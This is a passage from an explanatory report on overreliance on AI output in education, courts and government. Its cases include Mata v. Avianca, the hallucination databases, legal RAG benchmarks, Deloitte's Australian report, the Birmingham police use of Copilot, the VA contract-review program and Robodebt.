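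Some teachers have asked a chatbot whether it wrote their students' work. In May 2023 an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce did this with ChatGPT and threatened to fail students if the answer was yes. ChatGPT had no record of what it had written for other people, so its answer was only text that plausibly followed the question. The university said that nobody failed, and the editing history in Google Docs cleared at least one student.

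In October 2025 the Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported that Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90 percent of them related to AI. The university dismissed about a quarter of the cases after investigating. Students whose cases were dismissed still had to defend themselves, although a dismissal doesn't prove that a student was innocent. The university stopped using its AI detector in March 2025.

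User belief best explains the Texas case, because the instructor trusted ChatGPT to report accurately what it had written. Marketing probably matters more with commercial detectors. Their important claim is an accuracy figure rather than a word that makes the software sound human, and teachers can seldom check it because they rarely learn who really wrote an essay. Institutional pressure also plays a part, since a school that bans AI needs some way to enforce the ban. I know of no experiment that separates these causes.

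Schools have better evidence. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts and asking students to explain their work. A teacher can also look up an essay's references, since it is much easier to prove that a citation is fabricated than to prove anything from a suspicious style. A report on education in Newfoundland and Labrador contained such fabricated citations.

### Learning from a chatbot

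A student who asks a chatbot for help with homework may get a correct answer and learn nothing from it. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that tested this with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each session, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic and the students practised it. Some classes had only their books and notes. Others could also use one of two chatbots built on GPT-4. One worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The other had teachers' notes on each problem and common mistakes, and instructions to give hints rather than answers. Everyone then took an exam without any help.

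| Compared with students who had only books and notes | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | no significant difference |

These percentages are relative, so if the students with only books averaged 30 points out of 100 on the exam, a score 17 percent lower would be about 25. Many students with the ordinary chatbot had asked it for the answers. The hints seem to have prevented most of the harm, but even students who more than doubled their practice scores did no better on the exam.

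The same underlying model produced both results, so a school could learn very little from the label "AI tutor" on a package. The students also misjudged how the tools had affected them. Those with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the hints wrongly thought they had done better on the exam than the others.

Other experiments have found benefits. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) studied 194 students in a Harvard physics course. Each student learned one topic in class and another at home with an AI tutor, and half of them used the tutor first. On tests straight after the lessons, the students' median gain was more than twice as large with the tutor as in class, and they typically spent less time on the lesson. This was a demanding comparison because the classes used active exercises rather than a plain lecture. But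 the researchers had given the tutor worked solutions and designed it to take students through one step at a time. The study covered only two lessons at a very selective university and did not test how much students remembered months later.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a smaller trial that Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, a British education company, ran in five secondary schools. Google's model drafted messages to students who were stuck on mathematics problems, and human tutors checked each message before sending it. The tutors approved 76.4 percent with little or no editing. Students who got this help then solved 66.2 percent of the first problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7 percent for those whose tutors wrote the messages themselves. The trial had only 165 students and the companies were testing their own products, so the advantage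 could be smaller elsewhere. The trial shows that a chatbot can be useful when an expert checks its messages, but it did not test a chatbot working alone with a child.

De Simone and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, evaluated a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria in which students used Microsoft's Copilot with guidance from teachers. The students' English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations compared with students who were not in the programme, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 59th percentile. However, the comparison students got no extra lessons, so the study could not separate the effect of the chatbot from that of additional time with a teacher.

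In the Turkish experiment, user belief explains the students' mistake better than marketing does, because they got the chatbots from researchers and misjudged their own learning. Convenience must also have played a part, since asking for an answer is easier than working it out. Institutional pressure matters more when a school decides which chatbot to provide, because it may need to show results quickly. A company could truthfully advertise that its ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent, and a teacher who looked only at homework would see that improvement but not the loss, which appeared only when the students had to work without the chatbot.

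## Decisions in law

We know more about the mistakes chatbots cause in court than in schools, partly because judges publish their findings. The case that made the problem famous was a lawsuit over a knee injury.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck him on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because he had missed the two-year limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on airlines' liability. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had about 30 years' experience, but only in state courts, and the case was now in a federal court. His firm's research service gave him limited access to federal decisions, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used and assumed was "like a super search engine".

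In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel writes that Schwartz told ChatGPT to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit, rather than asking whether it does. The reply supported the argument but cited no cases, so Schwartz asked for some, then for specific rulings, and then typed "show me more cases". ChatGPT produced summaries and excerpts of decisions that did not exist.

Schwartz used his firm's research service to confirm two of the cases. He also searched for *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, couldn't find it, and still cited it to the court. He said he had thought that a missing case might be unpublished or hard to get. His colleague Peter LoDuca, who signed the filing because Schwartz could not appear in that court, read it for style but did not look up any of the cases.

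Avianca's lawyers then reported that they could not find most of the cases, and Castel ordered copies. The two lawyers submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written. A close reading of the *Varghese* excerpt would have raised doubts, because it starts as a claim over the death of George Varghese and then turns into a complaint by Anish Varghese, who missed a flight because of overbooking. Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it answered that *Varghese* "does indeed exist". He first told the court that ChatGPT had assured him its content was reliable, and later that its answer had confirmed his suspicions.

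In June 2023 Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake decision. He saw "nothing inherently improper" in using a reliable AI tool for assistance. He punished them for bad faith, because they had stood by the cases after several warnings and misled the court. He wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the mistake when Avianca's lawyers first raised it. A false belief about ChatGPT may explain the first filing, but not the lawyers' conduct over the next two months.

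### Counting the cases

In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) says he naively assumed that publicity about the Mata case would stop other lawyers from making the same mistake. His post links to a public database, also called *AI Hallucination Cases*, that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, had started that spring. The database lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material made up by generative AI. Most involve fabricated citations, but Charlotin also includes false quotations and misdescribed real cases. He leaves out mere allegations, with some exceptions at his discretion.

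The database had 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). It had 1,352 in April 2026, and the software vendor Vaquill (2026) reported 2,184 by 10 October. The latest count, 2,334, comes from Robert's (2026) ABA Journal profile of Charlotin, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

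A running total can only rise, so the number of new cases per quarter is a better measure of the trend. Robert reports that it fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools. Some of the fall may disappear as he finds older decisions. Between 17 May and 10 October, his total rose by 729, although the quarterly figures imply only about 600 new cases in that period.

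Nobody knows how many filings AI has helped to write, or how many of its errors went unnoticed. The 2,334 cases would be more than one in ten if there were 20,000 AI-assisted filings, but about one in 8,600 if there were 20 million. The studies that Kalish cites on people who represent themselves suggest that there are many AI-assisted filings. Charlotin doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem: "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

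UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) expresses more concern, because known cases include only those in which someone caught the error and a court reported it. Even counts of reported cases differ by source. In early June 2026, Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases, while the legal databases Lexis and Westlaw had attached warnings to 889 and 797 decisions, respectively.

Charlotin and the library may both be right. An invented case is fairly easy to catch, since anyone can search for it, so the database may include a good share of those that reached an attentive opponent. It will include far fewer of the errors in which a real case is misdescribed.

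### Research tools sold to lawyers

Lawyers who want something safer than a general chatbot can buy a research tool that searches a legal database and then has a language model write an answer from the results. LexisNexis, which sells one such tool, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext wrote that its product CoCounsel "does not make up facts". An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said that searching the database first reduced hallucinations in Westlaw's tool "to nearly zero".

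In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024; published in a journal in 2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three of these tools on 202 legal questions. They registered the questions in advance so that they couldn't choose ones the tools got wrong. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that did not support it.

| Tool, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, ignoring incomplete answers |
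|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 46% |

An incomplete answer was either a refusal or a correct answer without a citation. The last column, calculated from the others, matters most to a lawyer who has received a full answer. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated no more often than Lexis+ AI overall, but only because so many of its answers were incomplete. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without a database.

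LexisNexis's claim covered only linked citations, a limit that a busy reader might miss, and a link can lead to a real case that does not support the answer. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it linked to a real case that another judge had decided. A lawyer who checked only that the case existed would have missed the error. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because finding them requires reading the source and comparing it with the answer. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) had the same complaint about both companies' tools. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes judging every legal answer by whether the cited authority supports it for that court and date.

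The measured rates can't be used to estimate how often the tools fail in ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately included overruled cases, disagreements between courts and questions based on false premises. The tools also hallucinated often on general research questions, however. The tested versions are also old. The tests of Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI ended in April 2024, and LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool soon afterwards. The Westlaw product, tested that May, appeared to run on GPT-4.

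Newer tests have had mixed results. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance to test tools that compare laws across all 50 American states. Westlaw had advertised its tool's "current and thorough findings". Westlaw's tool got 58 percent of the questions right, and Lexis+ AI got 64 percent. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 50 percent. Lexis+ AI found only 29 percent of the provisions that existed. Westlaw's tool found 91 percent, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong.

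The researchers' own tool, STARA, scored 83 percent. Some of its apparent errors were provisions that government lawyers had missed during the six months they spent compiling the answers. Correcting for these raised its score to 92 percent. The researchers did not make the same correction for the commercial tools, whose scores may therefore be somewhat too low. They also had to shorten the background they gave Westlaw's tool, which accepted only 300 characters.

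Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared AI products with lawyers who did not use generative AI. Evaluators scored the answers to about 200 research questions without knowing who had written each answer. The lawyers averaged 69 percent, and the four AI products averaged between 74 and 78 percent. ChatGPT, which could search the web, was as accurate as the specialised products but cited weaker sources. This is good evidence that AI can do legal research at a professional level, though the lawyers may have lost points for writing shorter answers. But *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the market leaders were absent, and the rules let any company withdraw its product before publication. The results therefore don't show whether LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters has fixed the problems that Magesh and colleagues found.

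Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli built eight research systems from different search methods and language models for *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026). The share of answers with at least one unsupported or false claim ranged from 8 to 48 percent. The best system, which used GPT-5, had a rate of 8 percent on a civil code but 20 percent on European data protection law. A single advertised error rate could therefore mislead a lawyer about how often the same software makes mistakes in her own field.

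### Judges, prosecutors and police

Judges have also issued rulings with AI errors. In July 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out mistakes such as quotations that did not appear in the sources. The judges later told Senator Chuck Grassley that an intern had used ChatGPT for Neals's ruling and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search product, for Wingate's. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

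In a Georgia divorce case, the trial judge signed an order that the husband's lawyer had drafted, and it relied on two cases that did not exist. The state's Court of Appeals threw out the order in June 2025 and fined the lawyer $2,500. The judge could have made this mistake just by trusting the lawyer, without holding any false belief about AI.

Errors in rulings are more serious than errors in filings, because later courts may rely on them. Something like this nearly happened with *Varghese*, a fake decision that Castel attached to his opinion as an example. UNC Law Library recounts that Westlaw and Lexis both copied the decision's text into their databases, with working links to the citations inside it, but replaced the text with an image within days. Only one other court has since cited *Varghese*, as an example of the danger.

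England has had similar problems. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarises a search by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that found at least 25 affected cases in 2026. The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) lists more cases because it includes suspected ones and earlier years. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior prosecutor cited a non-existent precedent to the High Court, reportedly taken from an AI answer in an internet search. She may not have thought she was using a chatbot.

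In an assault case, a police officer uploaded interviews with the mother to Microsoft's Copilot and asked for a victim statement that would "make a judge or reader weep". The Court of Appeal left the four-year sentence in place but said that police should never prepare a witness statement in this way. The officer wanted moving prose, which Copilot can write, and had not mistaken Copilot for an expert. But the officer used that prose where the court needed a witness's own words.

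Courts have responded with new rules. In July 2025 California's courts adopted a rule for their own judges and staff that requires any court allowing generative AI to have a policy that includes checking its output. Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules in May 2026 to require people to verify in their filings that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. Some American courts instead require people to label documents written with AI. heise's *AI hallucinations in court* (2026) reports one lawyer's objection that AI is now part of ordinary office software, so almost every document would need a label. Florida's approach seems better because it targets citation errors directly, including those people make without AI.

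### When a machine supplies the evidence

A court may also have to decide whether to trust a computer's output as evidence. Until 2000, English prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, argued that this was burdensome and that most computer errors were either obvious or caused by people entering wrong data. Parliament repealed the requirement, and courts have since presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence otherwise. Once a defendant produces such evidence, the prosecution has to prove that the computer was reliable.

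The prosecutions based on Horizon show how hard it can be to produce that evidence. The Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system that did not use AI, in 1999. When Horizon recorded more money than a branch held, the Post Office treated the difference as a loss, and prosecuted many of the sub-postmasters who ran the branches. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures.

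One of them was Seema Misra, whom a jury convicted in 2010 of stealing about £75,000 from her branch in Surrey. She was pregnant when the judge sent her to prison. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for more of Horizon's data, but the trial went ahead without it. She needed evidence of faults to rebut the presumption, but the Post Office and Fujitsu, Horizon's supplier, held the records that might have contained it.

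In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament quashed most of the others in 2024. The presumption was not the only cause of these injustices. The Court of Appeal criticised the Post Office for not investigating properly and not disclosing what it knew about Horizon's faults.

Horizon did not converse or claim to think, so courts can trust a machine too much even without human-like wording. The presumption would also be little help in judging a language model's answers. A chatbot that invents a case may be working as designed, so showing that it had not malfunctioned would not show that its answer was true. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice began asking for views on reforming the presumption.

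American courts have faced challenges to risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A commercial program called COMPAS rated him high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that the company kept its formula secret, so he could not challenge how the score was calculated. He also argued that the score described a group rather than him. If 60 of every 100 people with a given score reoffend, a judge can't tell from the score whether a particular defendant is one of the 60.

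The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the information about himself used in the score, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But it said that judges must not use such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required written warnings that the formula is secret, that the score is based on group data, that some studies had raised concerns about bias against minorities, and that nobody had yet validated COMPAS for Wisconsin's population.

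The warnings call for caution with the score but don't specify how much weight a judge should give it. They may also fail to prevent automation bias, which persisted in Skitka's flight experiment despite a similar warning.

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert witness to have enough facts and to apply reliable methods reliably. A party may be able to avoid that test by offering a program's output without an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would require the output itself to meet the same standard before a court admits it, with an exception for "simple scientific instruments". Some critics fear that the rule would encourage parties to offer output without an expert whom the other side can question.

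The committee responsible took public comments on the rule until 16 February 2026. Later steps involve the Judicial Conference, the Supreme Court and Congress, so on the normal timetable the rule could not take effect before December 2027. The rule would not have helped Loomis, because it would apply only in federal courts, and the federal rules of evidence mostly don't apply at sentencing.

### Why people file the errors

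Lawyers who submit invented cases often say that they misunderstood the technology. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases involving lawyers, up to October 2025, and reports that in many of them the lawyer had not understood that AI tools may produce inaccurate results. But a lawyer who faces punishment has reason to plead ignorance, particularly where the court must find bad faith before it can impose sanctions. Schwartz claimed that, until the court threatened sanctions, he could not imagine ChatGPT inventing several cases, but Castel rejected this claim.

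Lack of time and money may matter as much. In Pfefferkorn's sample, 90 percent of the firms were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers, and she describes heavy caseloads and too little support. She also says that such firms dominate the profession, so the 90 percent alone doesn't show that their lawyers are more likely to make these errors. Schwartz's firm expanded its research subscription afterwards. But he had known about free websites where he could look up a citation, so cost better explains why he turned to ChatGPT than why he kept relying on cases he couldn't find.

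Ignorance may not be the main cause of these errors, because training does not always prevent them. One example is *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware ruling of 13 November 2026. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and that the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. After learning that quotations in his filing did not exist, he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the false account of the cases. He knew about the risk but still didn't do the tedious work of reading the decisions.

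The sellers' promises about legal citations can explain only some of the cases. Pfefferkorn found the tool named in 34 of her 114 cases. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of these, Westlaw's tools in six and Lexis's in three. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that people who filed briefs with such errors had most often used chatbots. Schwartz had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family. Its general reputation may have impressed him, but nobody had promised him that its citations were real.

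About 60 percent of the American cases in Charlotin's database involve people without lawyers, the group to whom the company DoNotPay advertised its "robot lawyer". These people may also get worse answers from AI systems. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that they describe their problems vaguely and start from mistaken ideas about the law, which a model may build its answer on. Tests by Das and colleagues give this some support, because the systems generally hallucinated more on questions written from a citizen's point of view than on those written from a legal expert's.

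Many of these people can't afford a lawyer, so using a chatbot may be a reasonable choice even for someone who knows it makes mistakes. The person still has to check the answer, which is harder without legal training. Cost does not explain every case, though, since Dela Torre, in Chicago, had lawyers and fired them.

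## Decisions in government

Unlike a court filing, a government report may have no opponent looking for mistakes before publication, and each official who handles it may assume someone else has checked the facts. In 2025, material from language models reached public decisions through advice bought from consultants, a plan for schools, police intelligence and a review of spending.

### Advice from consultants

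In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, a system for penalising people on unemployment benefits who miss appointments or don't meet other obligations. The department wanted to know whether the system's code followed the law and official policy. It agreed that Deloitte could use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the code.

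Deloitte also used AI for two tasks outside that agreement, as it explained in a letter that Australia's Department of Finance later released. Staff had AI tools complete some draft citations in a standard style, using a list of sources they supplied, and shorten a summary of a court case that Deanna Amato had brought against the government. Both tasks were clerical, and nobody was consulting the software as an expert on welfare law.

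The final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited two nonexistent books that it attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five pages. Letters and emails from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that the report also gave a false title to a real article by Terry Carney. Fortune (2025) reports that the corrected version removed fabricated quotations attributed to a federal judge.

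Deloitte first said that its staff had reviewed the AI output and caught some of the errors. Six weeks later, Deloitte's *Apology* (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, found the errors, and the department learned of them from a journalist. According to the department, Deloitte apologised at once but didn't tell it that AI had caused the errors.

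The department demanded the return of the final payment, A$97,587. According to a party press release, the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), Deloitte repaid it and the whole contract was worth A$440,000, so the refund was about 22 percent. The department published a corrected report in October 2025 and had to replace that version in February 2026. In its letter about the first correction, Deloitte said the report now disclosed the agreed use of AI on the code, but did not mention any disclosure of the AI use that had caused the errors.

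Deloitte maintained that the errors didn't affect its findings and recommendations. That may be true of the code analysis, since the errors Deloitte listed were in the citations and the case summary. But citations let readers check a recommendation without having to trust the firm. If the recommendations didn't depend on these sources, the sources were there mainly to lend authority. The department had trusted Deloitte rather than a chatbot, and that trust extended to whatever Deloitte's software had added.

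### A plan for schools

In January 2024, the government of Newfoundland and Labrador, a Canadian province, set up Education Accord NL to plan the next ten years of education. Two education professors, Anne Burke and Karen Goodnough, led the work, which cost C$755,000. Their 418-page report came out in August 2025. Nobody has publicly established who used AI for the report or what they asked it to do.

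Educators soon found that at least 15 of the education plan's sources were fabricated, according to Plagiarism Today's *Education Plan Cites Nonexistent Sources* (2025). The plan itself recommended teaching students about the ethics of AI. Price (2025), in *Canada*, quotes a CBC story about one of the false sources, a 2008 film called *Schoolyard Games*. CBC found the same citation in a University of Victoria style guide, which uses invented references to show students the correct format. A language model trained on such guides could easily reproduce the example as if the film were real.

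The Independent's *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government* reports that the education department blamed AI for the false citations. Burke and Goodnough said they didn't know where the errors came from and "can only assume that it happened with government". By then the province had a new government, whose education minister had less reason than his predecessor to defend the study because he had opposed it from the start. The government, which had taken the report offline, hired an editing firm to check every reference.

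The previous minister had said that the false citations never affected the recommendations. That is difficult to judge without matching each recommendation to its evidence. A second provincial report, Deloitte's C$1.6 million plan for staffing the health system, gives a clearer reason for concern. The Independent found at least four citations in it to work that doesn't exist. CTV News reports that one was to a supposed study of how cost-effective it is to recruit and keep health workers locally. Someone deciding where to recruit would have thought researchers had already measured this.

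### Police intelligence

On 16 October 2025 a safety advisory group in Birmingham, England, decided that fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv could not attend a match at Aston Villa. Such groups advise the local council on the safety of events, and this one relied mainly on West Midlands Police. The police had first planned for the fans to attend, but changed their minds after talking to Dutch police about violence around Maccabi's match in Amsterdam the year before.

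Part of the research came from Microsoft's Copilot. In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026), Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, compared the force's written report of 24 October with official Dutch documents and what Dutch police said.

| Claim in the police report | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi's latest match in Britain was against West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match |
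| 500 to 600 Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | Dutch police said that one person went into a canal, and he was a Maccabi fan |
| The same fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | Official reports mention one assault on one driver |
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch police said 1,200 |

The West Ham match came from a Copilot search. It can't have caused the ban, because it first appeared in a report written eight days after the ban, but the group planned to use that report to reconsider the ban, so the error could still have affected whether it stayed in place. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) cites confidential evidence that some of the claims about Amsterdam also came from Copilot, and that a letter the police sent on 10 October already contained some AI-sourced information. Cooke found that the police did not repeat the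 letter's inaccuracies when they briefed the group on 16 October, but that senior officers would have had them in mind.

Cooke blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits what one already believes. The officers could have accepted an answer that supported their view of the fans without thinking of Copilot as an expert. They also made similar mistakes without Copilot. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, called the figure of 5,000 officers a "professional assumption", while the Dutch commanders said they had been talking about a different match in Paris. Police did have strong intelligence that some people in Birmingham were talking about arming themselves, but their evidence to the group focused on the threat from Maccabi's fans.

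Checking a football result takes a minute, yet the false match went unnoticed despite several opportunities to catch it. Some of the report's material never went through the force's intelligence unit, and the officer in charge of intelligence for the real match did not help write the report. The Home Affairs Committee also criticised the advisory group for not challenging the police enough.

Guildford told the committee in December that the match came from "social media scraping", and in January that the force did not use AI. He corrected this by letter six days later. The committee concluded that he hadn't meant to mislead it, because nobody had told him about Copilot, but that he should have found out.

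The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has 'no confidence' in police chief* (2026) reports that the home secretary had no confidence in Guildford, who retired later that January. The Jewish Chronicle reports that his temporary successor suspended Copilot across the force. In August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC, said it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a member of staff. The staff member allegedly took false information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The watchdog has not yet decided whether any of the five has a case to answer.

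### Choosing contracts to cancel

In February 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to review their contracts within 30 days. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans, had about 76,000 contracts. The new Department of Government Efficiency assigned the review to Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of health care or government. He started on 17 March and had a first version of a program for the job the next day.

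ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the program's code. The program gave a language model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, roughly 2,500 words. The model extracted details such as the contract's value, then judged whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that the VA could cancel it. The main instruction was to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, but the instructions left important terms undefined.

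The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It valued about 1,100 of them at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. It flagged internet service for being several steps removed from patient care. In one contract, the model found none of the details it was supposed to extract but still labeled it "munchable". ProPublica found that this contract covered maintenance of ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients safely.

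Some of the program's bias towards cancelling contracts came from its instructions. The only changes ProPublica found in response to earlier mistakes dealt with contracts the program had failed to flag. A better model would have read more of each contract and made fewer mistakes about its value, but it would still have followed the same instructions.

Lavingia did not present the program as an authority. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. He said VA employees reviewed his list before anyone cancelled a contract, and that they corrected the values. The VA also described several rounds of review by contracting experts and senior staff, but employees told ProPublica they couldn't see who made the final decisions. Before Lavingia arrived, some had only a few hours to defend a contract, and one email limited the justification to 255 characters,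 though this doesn't show how reviewers treated his list.

ProPublica confirmed that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts, or about 1 percent of the list. One was for maintaining a gene sequencer used in cancer research. The VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts in all, or 0.8 percent of its total. We can't tell from these numbers whether being on the list made cancellation more likely. The VA had not published a full account, so it may have cancelled many more of the flagged contracts. In a June 2025 letter on the website of the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee (2025), two senators asked the VA's inspector general to investigate.

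### Robodebt

Deanna Amato, whose case Deloitte's software summarised wrongly, had challenged an Australian scheme known as Robodebt. The government used it from 2015 to 2019 to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The scheme compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency with their annual income in tax records. Its central calculation divided that annual income by 26, the number of fortnights in a year.

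Suppose a woman is out of work for the first half of the year. She claims benefits for 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. She then finds a job and earns A$26,000 in the second half. The scheme divides A$26,000 by 26, assumes she earned the resulting A$1,000 in each fortnight she claimed benefits, and calculates that she owes money. The division is correct, but benefits depend on her income in each fortnight, which the annual figure doesn't include.

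The government told people to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years before. In Amato's case, it conceded in November 2019 that averaging alone had not been enough to show that she owed the money. It later agreed to refund about A$721 million. In 2023, a royal commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Nobody marketed the Robodebt calculation as intelligent, and the "robo" in its name came from critics. It had authority because it came from the government and produced an exact sum. Like the Horizon prosecutions in Britain, it shows that people can defer to a machine's output without any AI marketing. Deference explains only part of what happened, though. Some people paid because debt collectors were pursuing them, whatever they thought of the calculation. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that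 such debts would not be lawful, but ministers and officials expected the scheme to save a great deal of money. Because Robodebt involved no AI marketing, it also can't show whether such marketing makes people defer more.

### "The system decided"

Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) argues that human-like wording is especially harmful in laws and official documents. A program produces an output, and then a person or institution decides to use it. The phrase "AI makes a decision" merges these steps and leaves out the people who chose the data, the goal and the threshold for action. The article warns that such wording can make responsibility seem less clear than it would if the text named the company that built the system and the agency that used it.

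The article proposes that laws describe systems with verbs such as "score", "rank" and "classify", and keep "decide" for human or institutional acts with legal or material effects. Instead of "AI verifies identity", a law could require an agency to say which contractor runs the face-matching software, what data the developer trained it on, and how close a match must be. An official could then check whether the contractor had complied, which nobody can do if the law requires a system to "recognise" people.

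Joseph Weizenbaum, who created ELIZA, complained in 1976 that computers in Vietnam had effectively chosen which hamlets to bomb, while the officers operating them had no idea what went on inside them. He also wrote that people had programmed the Pentagon's computers to turn true reports of the secret bombing of Cambodia into false ones. Admiral Thomas Moorer, the most senior American officer, regretted that he and others had become "slaves to these damned computers".

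The admiral's remark is a good example of what Brookings objects to, because he blamed the computers for a deception that people had ordered. The bombing of hamlets is a different problem. Weizenbaum himself wrote that the computers chose, but he meant to accuse the officers of giving up a choice that was theirs to make. We could make it clear who was responsible by writing that officers bombed the hamlets a computer had ranked highest, but the officers still couldn't have explained the ranking.

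The Brookings proposal is more convincing for laws than for ordinary prose. Lawyers argue over the exact words of a statute, but in the experiment by Hou and colleagues, human-like wording did not noticeably change whom readers held responsible. The Brookings article contains no measurements on this point, and its claim is only that precise language can improve results "at the margin".

The cases from 2025 suggest this is about right. Newfoundland's education department called the citations "generated by AI" unacceptable, but did not mention anyone who had used the AI or failed to check it. In Birmingham, someone at the police force described the West Ham match as "an AI hallucination". That explains how the false match arose but not why nobody looked it up, and the wording did not stop the watchdog from investigating individuals. Better verbs would not have solved the problem for VA employees,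 who needed to know who had the final say.

Reserving "decide" for people will also become harder as officials give AI agents longer tasks. An agent may choose among hundreds of intermediate steps that no official sees. A law can still make the government agency responsible for all these steps, but it would have to do so explicitly.

### What checking costs, and what refusing costs

Some public bodies have used AI with checks and got useful results. In 2025 the British government tested a program called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. Officials reviewed the themes it found, and the program then sorted the responses into them. Its results were nearly identical to those of human reviewers, and the differences barely affected which themes were most common. The government was testing its own product, but officials could see how often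 the program disagreed with people before they relied on it elsewhere. The VA lacked this kind of evidence when it used Lavingia's program.

The evidence for general office use is weaker. In a British trial of Copilot with 20,000 civil servants, users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. A separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found time savings on some tasks but no firm evidence that they made the department more productive. People may overestimate how much time they save, or spend the saved time on less important work.

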